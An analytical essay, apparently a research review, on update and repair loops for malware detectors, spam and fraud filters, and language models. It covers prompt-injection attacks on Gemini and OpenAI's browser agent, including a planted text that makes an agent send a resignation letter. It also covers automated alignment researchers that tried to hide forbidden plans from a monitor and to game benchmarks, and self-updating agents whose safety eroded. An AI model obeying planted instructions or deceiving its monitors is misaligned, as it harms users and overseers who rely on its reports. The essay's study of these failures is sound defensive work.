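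Li and colleagues attacked a malware detector again after each monthly update. They used Windows malware from March to December 2024. In a given month, 27% to 50% of the malware families had not appeared in the previous month sampled. After each of five monthly updates, they tested the detector on the following month's files, and it caught an average of 70.3% of undisguised malware.

Researchers tried two kinds of attack on malware that the detectors had caught. One altered working programs using only the detector's score, and it succeeded 12.9% of the time. The other used full knowledge of the detector to alter its numerical inputs, and it always succeeded. The second result is less alarming than it seems because the altered inputs may not correspond to any working program.

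When the defender had prepared for the right type of attack, hardening reduced the success rate of the program-altering attack to 5.1% and that of a weak number-altering attack to as little as 3.2%. Detectors trained against altered programs still failed every time against altered numbers, and training against altered numbers did not reliably protect against altered programs. A detector that failed 3.2% of the time against the weak number-altering attack failed 75.9% of the time against a stronger version of it.

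Hardening the detector further against altered programs made it miss more undisguised malware. The faster defence used disguised versions of recent malware only. It took 0.76 hours per update, compared with 0.24 for an ordinary update, and caught 70.0% of undisguised malware. A more thorough defence also disguised the older training data. It lowered the attack's success from 5.1% to 3.2%, but it took 18.4 hours and caught only 31.3% of undisguised malware.

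Multiplying the share of malware a detector catches by the share of attacks that fail gives a rough estimate of how much it would catch if attackers disguised every sample. The ordinary updated detector would catch about 61%, the lighter defence 66% and the thorough one 30%. The estimate is rough because the researchers measured attack success only on samples that all the detectors had caught. A company that judged its updates solely by attack success would choose the thorough defence, which would catch the least malware by this estimate.

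### When both sides keep learning

In each of these two studies, one side stops adapting. *REPLICANT*'s attacker stays the same during the three-year test, and Li and colleagues' defender prepares for an attack but is never exposed to the attacker's response. In *Adapting Under Fire*, Rivas, Saika and colleagues (2025) let both sides keep adapting. They study network intrusion detection, in which a classifier inspects data packets passing through a network. A "red agent" learns to alter malicious packets so that the classifier lets them through, and a "blue agent" learns how best to update the classifier.

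The blue agent can choose among four kinds of update:

- train on a random selection of recent traffic;
- request labels for the most doubtful packets;
- train on a mixture of typical and unusual packets;
- treat the classifier's own confident predictions as if they were correct labels, which is cheap but could let planted data mislead it.

The blue agent earns 10 points whenever accuracy is above a threshold. Otherwise, it earns 50 times the gain in accuracy minus 10 times the share of the training data used. For example, an update that raises accuracy by four percentage points with 5% of the data earns 50 × 0.04 − 10 × 0.05 = 1.5 points. Rivas and colleagues report that the agent improved accuracy by 30% in two or three updates of only 25 to 30 samples each.

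That recovery was fast and needed very little data, but the conditions were favorable. The traffic came from two recordings of about five days each, made in 2017 and 2023, and the adaptation came from the red agent's changes. The blue agent also receives the classifier's current accuracy and error rates, which someone can calculate only if they know which packets are malicious. In the paper's example of a financial company, analysts find this out hours later, when an intruder may already have finished. The experiment therefore shows how few samples an update may need, but provides much less evidence about how long a real defender would take to get them.

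The blue agent would probably pass the causal test for whether the loop is an agent, because it chooses updates for their effect on accuracy. Yet it can do only four things to one classifier, receives only statistics about traffic and errors, and gets a reward that doesn't depend on whether anybody keeps it running. An updater can therefore learn a strategy against an adapting opponent while having few of the properties that make agents worrying.

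None of these experiments compares an updated service with an autonomous defender that has equal resources, so they can't settle whether updates restore parity. A direct test would give both defenders the same 400 labels a month, the same computing time and the same access to files. Each would face an attacker that retrains after every release. The autonomous defender could decide what to investigate and which new features to build, while the service would follow its fixed update procedure. *REPLICANT*'s jump from 8.7% to 91.3% suggests that the comparison would be most informative just after the attacker acquires a modification that neither defender has trained against. If the autonomous defender recovered sooner, the experimenters could add the features it built to the service's update loop and see whether any advantage remained.

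## Red-teaming and repair loops for language models

Companies that build large language models train them to resist attacks by using attacks that worked, much as researchers did with malware detectors. But a language model's inputs are harder to limit than a malware detector's. A model that reads email or browses the web receives both instructions and data as text. An attacker can plant an instruction in a web page or a calendar invitation, and the model may follow it as if the user had written it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. In a jailbreak, the user instead words a request so that the model breaks its developer's rules.

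A developer's loop for either problem usually has five steps:

1. People or programs generate attacks on the current model.
2. A grader, usually another program, records which attacks succeeded.
3. The developer trains the model on those attacks, paired with the responses it should have given, or adds a filter to block them.
4. Testers check whether the new version has become less useful. A model that refuses to read any email is safe from planted instructions, but nobody would want it.
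5. The developer releases the new version and returns to step 1.

The loop's results depend heavily on whether the testers generate new attacks on each version or reuse the old ones.

### Old attacks and new ones

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop that Google DeepMind runs for its Gemini models. In the main test, a user asks Gemini to summarise an email or calendar invitation that an attacker has written. The attacker wants the model to send out private information from earlier in the conversation, such as a passport number. The attack succeeds only if the model calls the function that sends the right number. The attacker doesn't know the number, and the same planted text has to work in many conversations. Even so, at least one of three attack programs succeeded more than 70% of the time in every setting against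 an undefended Gemini 2.0, and a highly successful attack cost less than $10 to produce.

To prepare Gemini 2.5, the team generated thousands of successful attacks in varied conversations. To get examples of the right response to each, they ran the model with an added warning not to reveal private information, and kept the answers that ignored the planted instruction and did what the user had asked. They then trained Gemini 2.5 on the results.

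The team first replayed attacks it had developed against Gemini 2.0. These had succeeded 92% of the time against the old model but succeeded only 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. The team then had the attack programs search for new attacks against Gemini 2.5. The table gives the success rates for stealing a passport number.

| Function under attack | Attack program | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
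| Email | A | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | B | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | C | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | A | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | B | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | C | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47%, which matches the average fall in percentage points across these six rows. But an adaptive opponent would choose the best program, whose success rate fell by 46 points for email and only 5 for the calendar. The training data included the email function but not the calendar function, so the repair may have helped much more when it covered the tool under attack. *REPLICANT*'s hardened malware detectors were similarly weak against modifications outside their training. The best program also used fewer queries to find its strongest attacks on Gemini 2.5 (2,160 each) than on Gemini 2.0 (2,700 and 4,320).

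These figures are for the model alone, without the other safeguards in Google's products. Gemini 2.5 is also more capable than 2.0, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the training. According to Shi and colleagues, the greater capability probably made the improvement smaller, because models that follow instructions better can be easier to attack. They had tested successive Gemini versions since early 2024 and found that resistance to planted instructions did not improve along with general ability. An update that makes a model more capable can therefore introduce new vulnerabilities.

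The warning by itself did more than the retraining. In the calendar test, it reduced the best program's success against Gemini 2.0 from 100% to 10.8%, and adding it to Gemini 2.5 brought the rate down to 6.2%. The warning works by narrowing what the model may do. It tells the model not to reveal private information at all, which would hinder a user who wants the assistant to send a passport number to a travel agent. The team also suspects that the warning suits their simple test, in which the attacker needs only one extra function call, and might fail against a longer attack.

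Shi and colleagues tried eight defences of this kind against the three attack programs. In 16 of the 24 combinations, attacks developed with the defence in place did at least as well as attacks developed without it. Other researchers found in 2025 that many published defences failed once attackers adapted to them.

The loop's fourth step seems to have gone well. The hardened Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1392, on par with other leading models, on a public leaderboard where people compare models' answers. The extra training therefore probably didn't make the model much less useful, although we can't tell from this score how the same model would have done without it.

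### Repairs after release

Developers can also wait for new attacks to appear and then respond quickly. *Rapid Response* (2024), a paper partly funded by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested this approach on jailbreaks. After seeing a few examples of a new jailbreak, the defender uses a program to generate many similar ones and trains a guard on them. In the paper's benchmark, this substantially reduced the success of jailbreaks both like and unlike those examples, with a modest increase in refusals of harmless requests. The approach depends on somebody noticing the jailbreak, and the paper lists real-time detection as a problem that still needs research.

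OpenAI combines this kind of response with its own search for attacks. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack an agent that reads web pages and clicks and types in the user's browser. The attacker proposes a planted text, a simulator runs the browser agent on it, and the attacker revises the text after reading a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and the planted text led the agent to send the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead.

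OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against these attacks and released it to all users. The loop also feeds discoveries into monitoring and other safeguards, and OpenAI can add techniques it sees real attackers use. OpenAI's own attacker can see the agent's full reasoning, which users can't, so a developer's loop could find some attacks before outsiders do. But outsiders need only one attack that works, and they can start with whatever the latest update missed.

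OpenAI gives no success rates before or after the update, so its account is evidence that the loop exists and finds serious failures, but not of how well the repair worked. The company expects to work on the problem for years and doubts that anyone will ever fully solve it. It advises people to leave the agent logged out of websites where possible and to give it specific tasks instead of broad ones. Both recommendations narrow the service's specification, as DeepMind's warning does.

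The attacker is arguably the most agent-like part of this loop. It learns which texts change another system's behaviour, and can steer the browser agent through tens or even hundreds of steps. Its task is still bounded, because it returns an attack and people decide how to respond. Drexler's CAIS model can accommodate a red-team service like this, but a loop in which AI also designs the repair is a harder case.

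### When AI designs the repair

Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have begun to automate that step. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) introduced an agent that repairs a language model's safety failures with minimal human intervention. A larger study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), gave ten kinds of failure to teams of agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. The failures included jailbreaks, prompt injection, deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong).

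Each team had five agents, which worked in parallel on one failure for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it. A monitoring program checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the result. The agents shared their results and started again.

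For each benchmark *b*, the score was the share of the gap to perfection that the method closed:

closed(*b*) = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

If a model improves from 0.4 to 0.7, for example, the method has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the share closed over three to five benchmarks. Because a geometric mean multiplies its terms, a method that left any benchmark unimproved scored zero overall.

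The agents improved the models on all ten failures. According to Anthropic's summary, they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For every failure, the top method also improved performance on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged general ability, but their check used only a few hundred questions per model and could catch only losses larger than roughly 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten chosen methods, by between 9.5 and 12 points for five failures, including jailbreaks and prompt injection. Each fall was small enough to be due to chance, but the consistent pattern suggests that the repairs made the models worse at following instructions.

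The study also included 28 human researchers, each with at least a year's experience in AI safety and a paper on one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to propose a method, and submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. At about $4 an hour per agent, five agents cost roughly $128 in that time, not counting the computers that trained the models. A researcher paid $150 an hour could cost up to $1,200.

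Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't test and improve their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, which favours lucky scores. Anthropic's figures for deception are even less comparable, because the 85% of the gap closed by agents is an average of the best methods from several runs, while the 20% for humans is an average of all the proposals from six researchers. More informatively, another 30 runs in the study, each starting from a human idea, did no better than runs in which the agents chose their own direction. For failures that people can already measure, current agents may not need a person to tell them what to try.

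The benchmarks stayed the same throughout the study, and no opponent responded to the repairs. This was true even for jailbreaks and prompt injection, the failures that most clearly involve an attacker. Gemini's results on old and new attacks show how misleading a fixed set can be. The experiment therefore gives good reason to expect faster repairs of known failures, but little reason to expect that repairs will keep up with an attacker who adapts to them.

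People also decided what to measure. Agents have nothing to improve when no benchmark measures a failure. Anthropic says its tests before release did not reveal the severe misalignment behind a series of cybersecurity incidents. It added tests for the behaviours involved only after the incidents, much as an antivirus company may first learn of a new virus from an infected customer.

### How much of an agent the repairer is

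The automated researchers show the kind of responsiveness that the causal test for agency is meant to detect, although nobody ran the test on them. For example, when working on jailbreaks, they switched to a different training method once it scored better. They plan experiments, search the web and know a good deal about AI research. But each agent starts a new session for every attempt, carries over only a file of notes, and stops after two days at most. The agents received no reward for staying in operation, and the study did not test whether they would try to.

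The cheating that Chen and colleagues found is more informative about the risk. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent retrained the same model in the hope of scoring higher by chance. In ten, it created training data that imitated a benchmark's format while trying to avoid detection. In eight, it tried to hide a forbidden plan from the program that reviewed proposals. Some cases fall into more than one group. None of the methods that the study reported as its best came from these attempts.

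An agent that disguises its plan is choosing words to win a reviewer's approval, which is a step towards a higher score. The numbers are small, and the agents often described the cheating openly in their reasoning. But the monitor was itself Claude Opus 4.8, and Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. More capable agents in a repair loop might hide more of this behaviour, which would be a serious problem if people relied on the loop's own scores to decide which updates to release.

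In another experiment, closer to a real product, Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours, Sonnet's best solution scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet could only create training data, not change the training method, so even a narrowly limited updater can evidently make much of the repair. The 65% probably overstates its success, though, because Sonnet had worked to improve its score on that same audit.

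### What it means for Claude to "lead"

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers AI research and development in general. Its most widely reported figure is that Claude "leads" 26% of this work at Anthropic, up from less than 1% in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic used a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (fully autonomous AI). Level 4, "leads", means that AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, where AI at least does large pieces under close direction, and none was at level 5.

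The definition is mainly about how much of a task the AI does, not who chose the task or why. A request to find and test a repair for a particular jailbreak could reach level 4 and still be a bounded service with a clear end. So the rise from 1% to 26% doesn't show that the process as a whole has acquired its own goals, but if the figure is right, it does show that people are leaving many more of the intermediate decisions to AI. The people who direct the loop then know less about how each update came about unless they investigate.

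Claude also did much of the measuring. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, messages and documents for July 2026. Claude investigated how staff and AI carried them out, and separate copies of Claude assigned the levels. This prevents a copy from rating its own answer, but all the copies may tend to overrate what Claude does. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

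In May 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). METR thought that a survey about the use of the model provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

METR later got much closer access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. This supports Anthropic's claim that AI now does a substantial part of the work, and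 the support doesn't rest on Claude's ratings alone. It doesn't show whether better models help defenders more than attackers, who can use them too. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning behind the main conclusions.

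## Systems that keep learning while in use

The repair loops for language models change a model between releases. Each version stays the same while in use, so people have a chance to test it before release. Drexler relies on this separation between learning and use. His critics worry about systems that learn or plan while they run, and how much weight that worry deserves depends on what can change during use.

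| Arrangement | What changes | When | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | Nothing | Never | A spam filter nobody updates |
| Scheduled retraining | Weights | At each release | A filter that engineers retrain monthly |
| Online weight updates | Weights | After each case or small batch | A filter that adjusts after every spam report |
| Stored memory, frozen weights | Notes the model reads before acting | After each task | An assistant that records how it handled an invoice |
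| Self-written data or tools | Training examples, programs or instructions | When the system writes new ones | An assistant that writes an invoice-sorting program and reuses it |

A product can combine several of these. An assistant with frozen weights may therefore act differently on Friday than it did on Monday.

### Why most models wait for the next release

Online weight updates seem well suited to countering an opponent who changes tactics every day. Their main technical problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old abilities as it learns new ones. *CLaaS* (2026), which proposes a way for models to learn from experience while in use, cites research on the problem from as early as 1989 and more recent evidence that larger language models forget more.

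Networks forget because old and new tasks share weights. Suppose a tiny model has two weights, *w₁* and *w₂*, both equal to 1. For an old kind of message, it correctly outputs *w₁* + *w₂* = 2. For a new kind, it should output *w₁* = 3. Training on the new messages alone raises *w₁* to 3 and leaves *w₂* unchanged, so the output for old messages becomes 4. Training on a mixture of old and new messages would also move *w₂* toward −1, the value that makes both outputs correct when *w₁* is 3. This remedy, called rehearsal or replay, requires the old data, which the people updating a model often don't have.

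Forgetting is a particular problem when a system has an opponent. If a spam filter adapts only to this week's spam, spammers can go back to last year's messages, which the filter may no longer recognize.

*A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces much of the forgetting in language models to words missing from the new training text. A model keeps a set of weights for each token (a word or part of one) in its vocabulary, and each training step on new text slightly lowers the scores of absent tokens. Adam, a common training method, divides each weight's update by the typical size of its recent gradients, so these slight pushes become full-sized steps. A weight whose gradient is always 0.001 moves about as far as one whose gradient is always 1. A small change to the training method removed between 39.4% and 67.9% of the forgetting in seven stable settings, with models of up to 12 billion parameters.

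Researchers writing in 2026 still describe scheduled updates as normal. According to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), providers update deployed language models centrally every few weeks or months, not after each conversation. *TFGN* (2026) gives two options for adding something like a new language to a model already in use: retrain it fully, which costs too much for the largest models, or attach small extra modules for particular tasks. Neither paper surveyed actual products, so there may be exceptions. Testing is another reason to wait, besides forgetting, because a provider that changes the weights after every conversation never has a finished version to test.

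Most deployed models still have frozen weights, but companies can now adapt an assistant a great deal without changing them. Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) note in *SEABench* that agents which update their own memory, instructions and tools have become popular, especially where the agent runs on another company's model and its developers can't change the weights. Frozen weights are therefore weaker evidence than they used to be that the whole system stays the same.

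### A model that writes its own lessons

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) let a small language model write its own training data. The model read a passage and listed some of its implications. The researchers trained it on the passage and the list, then asked it questions about the passage without showing it the text again. In an outer loop of reinforcement learning, they picked out the lists that led to the best answers and trained the model to write more like them.

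Without training on the passages, the model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the passages alone raised this to only 33.5%, and adding the model's own lists raised it to 39.7%. After two rounds of the outer loop, the figure was 47.0%, slightly better than the 46.3% the model reached with lists written by the much larger GPT-4.1.

These results fall far short of a defence against a live opponent. When the model learned passages one after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually declined. Testing each list took 30 to 45 seconds, so a round of 50 passages with five lists each would take two to three hours if the tests ran one at a time. Every passage also came with questions and correct answers, whereas a new kind of spam reaches a filter before anyone has labelled it.

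The outer loop would probably pass the causal test for agency, since it favours lists for their effect on the model's answers. But it scores each list right after a single update, so the model has no obvious reason to accept worse answers now in return for better ones later. Other researchers had already tested whether scoring this soon can be relied on.

### Learners that shift their own inputs

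A news site that predicts which articles people will click can make better predictions, or it can change its readers until they are easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied when a learner will change its own inputs in this way. They call the incentive to do so "hidden" if the learner does not act on it.

In one test, a learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its reward in each round depends on both moves.

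| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting raises the learner's reward by 0.5 in the current round but lowers it by 1 in the next. The researchers set the learner to maximise only its current reward, so it should defect. Cooperation is the worrying result because it means the learner gives up reward now to improve its future situation.

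In another test, a learner predicts two random numbers that are zero on average. Zero is the best prediction for both in the current round, but predicting more than 0.5 for one makes the next round easier by removing the randomness from the other. That prediction adds at least 0.25 to the current round's expected squared error.

Ordinary learners almost never sacrificed current reward for later gains in either test. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop of meta-learning, a process that learns how the learners should learn. Their method, population-based training, runs many learners side by side. Every *T* rounds, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as how fast they learn. The rewards didn't change, and each learner still optimized only for the current round. Yet with large populations and short intervals, learners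 often began to give up current reward for later gains.

Cooperating in a round always lowers a learner's score for that round by 0.5. But a learner that cooperates with probability *p* in every round has an average score of *p*/2 − 1/2, which is highest when it always cooperates. The outer loop compares learners by their scores, so it tends to copy the cooperators.

The period over which the outer loop scores the learners is part of the cause. With a different outer loop, which maximised total reward over *T* rounds, learners cooperated only if *T* was greater than 1, but population-based training produced cooperation even with *T* = 1. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it is more likely to be in the better row of the table. The benefit of that earlier move is then counted towards its current one.

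A learner can make the same mistake without an outer loop. A simple learner that estimated the average reward of each move ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, but only when the researchers gave it a special starting point. Without that, it always learned to defect. So a short scoring period removes the incentive to invest in the future, but it doesn't stop a learner from attributing the results of its past behaviour to its present behaviour.

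Krueger and colleagues also tried moving every learner to a different copy of the environment after each round, so that a learner that cooperates improves the score of the rival that takes its place. This "context swapping" reduced the behaviour to almost the level of ordinary learners in both tests, although learners in groups of ten with *T* = 1 still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

### When the inputs are people

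The researchers then simulated a news recommender with ten types of users and ten types of articles. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw became more likely to return. The effect on interest has some basis in experiments they cite, in which seeing a fake news story even once made people more likely to believe it.

With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users also changed faster. When Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders of equal accuracy, those using population-based training caused more change only once accuracy exceeded 60%, which suggests that a recommender has to be fairly accurate before it benefits from changing its audience. Context swapping didn't help here. The copies of the user population grew apart, so a learner moved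 between them kept being given different users.

They call the simulation "extremely crude" and built the influence on users into it. It is therefore evidence that an outer loop can strengthen such an influence, but not that any real recommender does this.

Update loops for ordinary services can have the same structure. Suppose a mail provider gives different groups of customers different filters and keeps the filter with the best results. A filter could get the best results by driving away customers whose mail is hard to classify, even if nobody intended that. Judging the filters only on last month's mail wouldn't prevent this if each filter had influenced who was still sending and receiving that mail. The provider could instead test every filter on the same stored mail, so that none benefits from having changed its own inputs. But stored mail can't show how spammers would react to each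 filter, which the provider also needs to know.

### Agents that learn from their own successes

Recent experiments have examined agents that improve by saving notes, instructions or programs from earlier tasks. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents saved notes on how they completed harmless web and household tasks, while the models' weights stayed frozen. All seven models tested then carried out more harmful requests on all three benchmarks. On one web-browsing benchmark, the share rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

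The notes were harmless, but they described how to complete tasks and never when to refuse. A longer prompt doesn't explain the result, because in a version where the agent updated its notes continuously, GPT-4o carried out 51% of the harmful requests, compared with 38% when the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. Adding notes about refusals limited this effect but also made the agent worse at harmless tasks, apparently because it refused too many of them.

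Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found similar problems with other kinds of updates. One coding agent refused 99.4% of harmful requests at first, but 54.4% after three rounds of saving strategies from programming tasks. Telling it to treat its memories only as references raised the rate to 66.9%. Agents that wrote and reused their own tools acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, for example by unpacking a file without checking whether it would overwrite something important.

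The decline in safety can be gradual or sudden. Models that trained on their own data became gradually less safe over 200 steps. But a simulated customer-service agent with a memory showed no decline until between its 50th and 60th rounds, when it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It concluded that refunds earn high ratings, and its safety collapsed. One rating was enough to trigger this change, and a monthly safety test could miss such a change for weeks.

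Das and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Grok 4.3, as personal assistants. Assistants that had updated themselves failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while unchanged assistants failed none. This overstates the difference, because the researchers searched for tests that the unchanged assistants would pass. Across all the tests tried during that search, the updated assistants failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the unchanged ones failed 833 (24%). That comparison is fairer, though it still comes from a search for failures. The updates also raised the share of tasks completed in the 720 tests from 35.7% to 47.2%. The assistants received feedback on whether they had completed a task but not on whether they had done so safely, so it isn't surprising that task completion improved and safety didn't.

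All these systems were already agents before they began updating themselves, so the experiments can't show that updating turns a service into an agent. Zhao, Shao, Das and their colleagues also didn't focus on whether the agents planned further ahead or tried to stay in operation. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) comes closer to the question. In its experiments, agents abandoned the limits they had learned in training when self-interested behaviour brought higher rewards, and this behaviour could spread from one agent to others.

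The more immediate problem for Drexler's model is that these updates, unlike retraining a spam filter, can change a service's specification. An assistant that writes a new tool can do something it couldn't do before, and a saved note such as "always include the full record" can override a limit its builders set. If nobody reviews these changes, tests done before release are weak evidence of what the assistant will do a month later.

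### Lessons from an opponent

The agents in these experiments went wrong without an attacker, but an opponent who can supply some of the data a system learns from can cause harm more directly. In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that was supposed to learn from its conversations. Users sent it many racist and abusive messages, and within a day it was posting similar ones and Microsoft had taken it offline. Some of its worst posts reportedly just repeated what users had told it to say, so the episode is weaker evidence about learning than its fame suggests. Still, Microsoft had let strangers influence what its product said without first checking their contributions.

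In data poisoning, attackers plant data to change what a system learns. Suppose a spam filter scores the word "prize" by how users treat messages that contain it. Users have reported 400 of these messages as spam and moved 10 out of the junk folder, a ratio of 40 to 1. Spammers then open accounts, send themselves messages containing the word, and move 390 of them out of the junk folder. The ratio is now 1 to 1, so the filter no longer treats the word as a sign of spam.

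Spammers can also use reports to manipulate a filter that is retrained on a schedule, but the provider has time to look for suspicious accounts and compare the new filter with the old one. If the filter updates after every report, spammers can see immediately whether their reports are working.

Stored memory is open to the same kind of attack. Das and colleagues cite work in which attackers corrupted an agent's memory through ordinary conversation alone. A planted note is easier to remove than a planted training example, because it can be deleted once it is found. Undoing a training example's effect on a model's weights usually means going back to an earlier version and losing whatever the model has learned since.

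## Spam filters and payment fraud detection in use

Planted reports are only one of the tricks that spammers have tried since the 1990s. Spam filters and the systems that banks use to detect payment fraud have both worked since then against people who earn their living by getting past them. A fraud detector is a bounded service like a spam filter, because it only decides whether a payment looks safe enough to approve. Both have been in use for much longer than any experiment has run, and their history shows which changes the programs made by themselves and which ones people had to make.

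### From word lists to verified senders

Programmers wrote the first spam filters as lists of suspicious words and phrases. In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), Paul Graham reported that filtering on the word "click" alone would catch 79.7% of his spam and wrongly flag 1.2% of his other mail. Spammers soon switched to spellings such as "V1agra" and "un$ubscribe", according to MCPmag's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003). Somebody then had to add each new spelling to the list by hand.

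Graham's filter was a form of naive Bayes, the method Dalvi and colleagues later tested, and it learned from the messages its user marked as spam. Hardly any wanted mail contains "V1agra", so once the user has marked a few examples, the filter can treat the disguised word as a sign of spam without a programmer's help.

*Better Bayesian Filtering* (2003) dates the first papers on Bayesian spam filtering to 1998, about four years before most people heard of the method. By December 2002, Graham's filter let through about one of the 315 spam messages he received each week. It had learned from his mail alone and he measured it himself, but others had similar results. *Some Plan(s) for Spam*, a post on Coding Horror, reported 95% accuracy after a day and nearly 99% after two months.

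Spammers kept going despite good filters, partly because sending another million messages costs them so little. Graham had expected them to give up if everyone filtered this well (*Will Filters Kill Spam?*, 2002). Spammers padded their messages with innocent words, an attack that both Dalvi and colleagues and Lowd and Meek studied, and around 2006 many of them put their text inside pictures. Engineers had to add software to read the pictures, and spammers responded with speckled backgrounds and wavy letters.

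Other defences judged the sender instead of the message. Volunteers and companies kept lists of addresses that had sent spam, and users complained to spammers' internet providers. Spammers kept fresh accounts ready, as Graham noted in *Stopping Spam* (2003), but the faster they lost accounts, the more they paid to replace them. Later they sent their mail through thousands of hijacked home computers that had no record of sending spam. In November 2008, network companies disconnected McColo, a hosting firm whose servers controlled several networks of hijacked computers. Spam fell by more than half worldwide without any improvement in filters, and took months to recover.

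Large mail providers now train neural networks on reports from many users, but people still redesign the networks. Google's researchers built a new way of representing text to cope with misspellings and odd characters, which are much the same trick as the "V1agra" spelling spammers used two decades earlier. In 2023 Google announced that the method had raised Gmail's spam detection rate by 38% and cut false alarms by 19.4%.

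In February 2024 Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to authenticate their mail, which proves what internet domain it came from. Google applies the rule to senders of about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts, and also requires an easy way to unsubscribe and a low rate of complaints. A spammer can still buy a domain and authenticate mail from it, but complaints count against that domain, and it is harder to pass the mail off as coming from a bank's domain.

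Google said in 2023 that Gmail blocked more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, nearly 15 billion messages a day. If 0.1% got through, users would still receive about 15 million of these messages a day. In 2015, Google said that under 0.05% of wanted mail landed in the spam folder. The company measured its own product in both cases, and it can't count missed messages that nobody reports.

### Scoring a payment

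When someone pays by card, the shop's bank asks the bank that issued the card to approve the payment, and the issuing bank must answer while the customer waits. A model computes a risk score from details such as the amount and the terminal, and the bank declines or queries payments with high scores. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a system that combines the scores of two classifiers. One learns from older payments whose labels have arrived in the usual way, and the other learns from recent alerts that investigators have checked.

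Fraud is far rarer among payments than spam is among messages. According to the EBA and ECB's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, about 17.06 million of 111.05 billion card payments in 2024 were fraudulent, or one in 6,500. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fraud and flags only 0.1% of honest payments. Among a million payments, it flags about 138 fraudulent ones and 1,000 honest ones, so 88% of its alarms are wrong. For half of them to be right, it could flag no more than about one honest payment in 7,200. (The official count leaves out attempts that banks blocked, so a real detector sees somewhat more fraud than this.)

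Banks often learn that a payment was fraudulent only when the customer notices and disputes it. Some customers rarely check their statements, as *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) points out, so some frauds stay labelled as legitimate payments in the data. Banks also employ too few investigators to check more than a small share of alerts.

*The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured how long a bank took, in a real system, to block compromised cards after the first fraud. The bank blocked only 1% of them within an hour, 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days.

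### What the delay costs

These figures allow a rough estimate of the benefit of faster retraining. The estimate assumes that a new trick hits 50 cards at the start of each day and that the detector needs 200 labelled cases to learn it. It uses the measured figure of 30% of cards labelled after one day, and assumes that this share then rises evenly to 90% after ten days.

| Time since the trick began | Cards hit | Cards labelled |
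|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 50 | 15 |
| 4 days | 200 | 80 |
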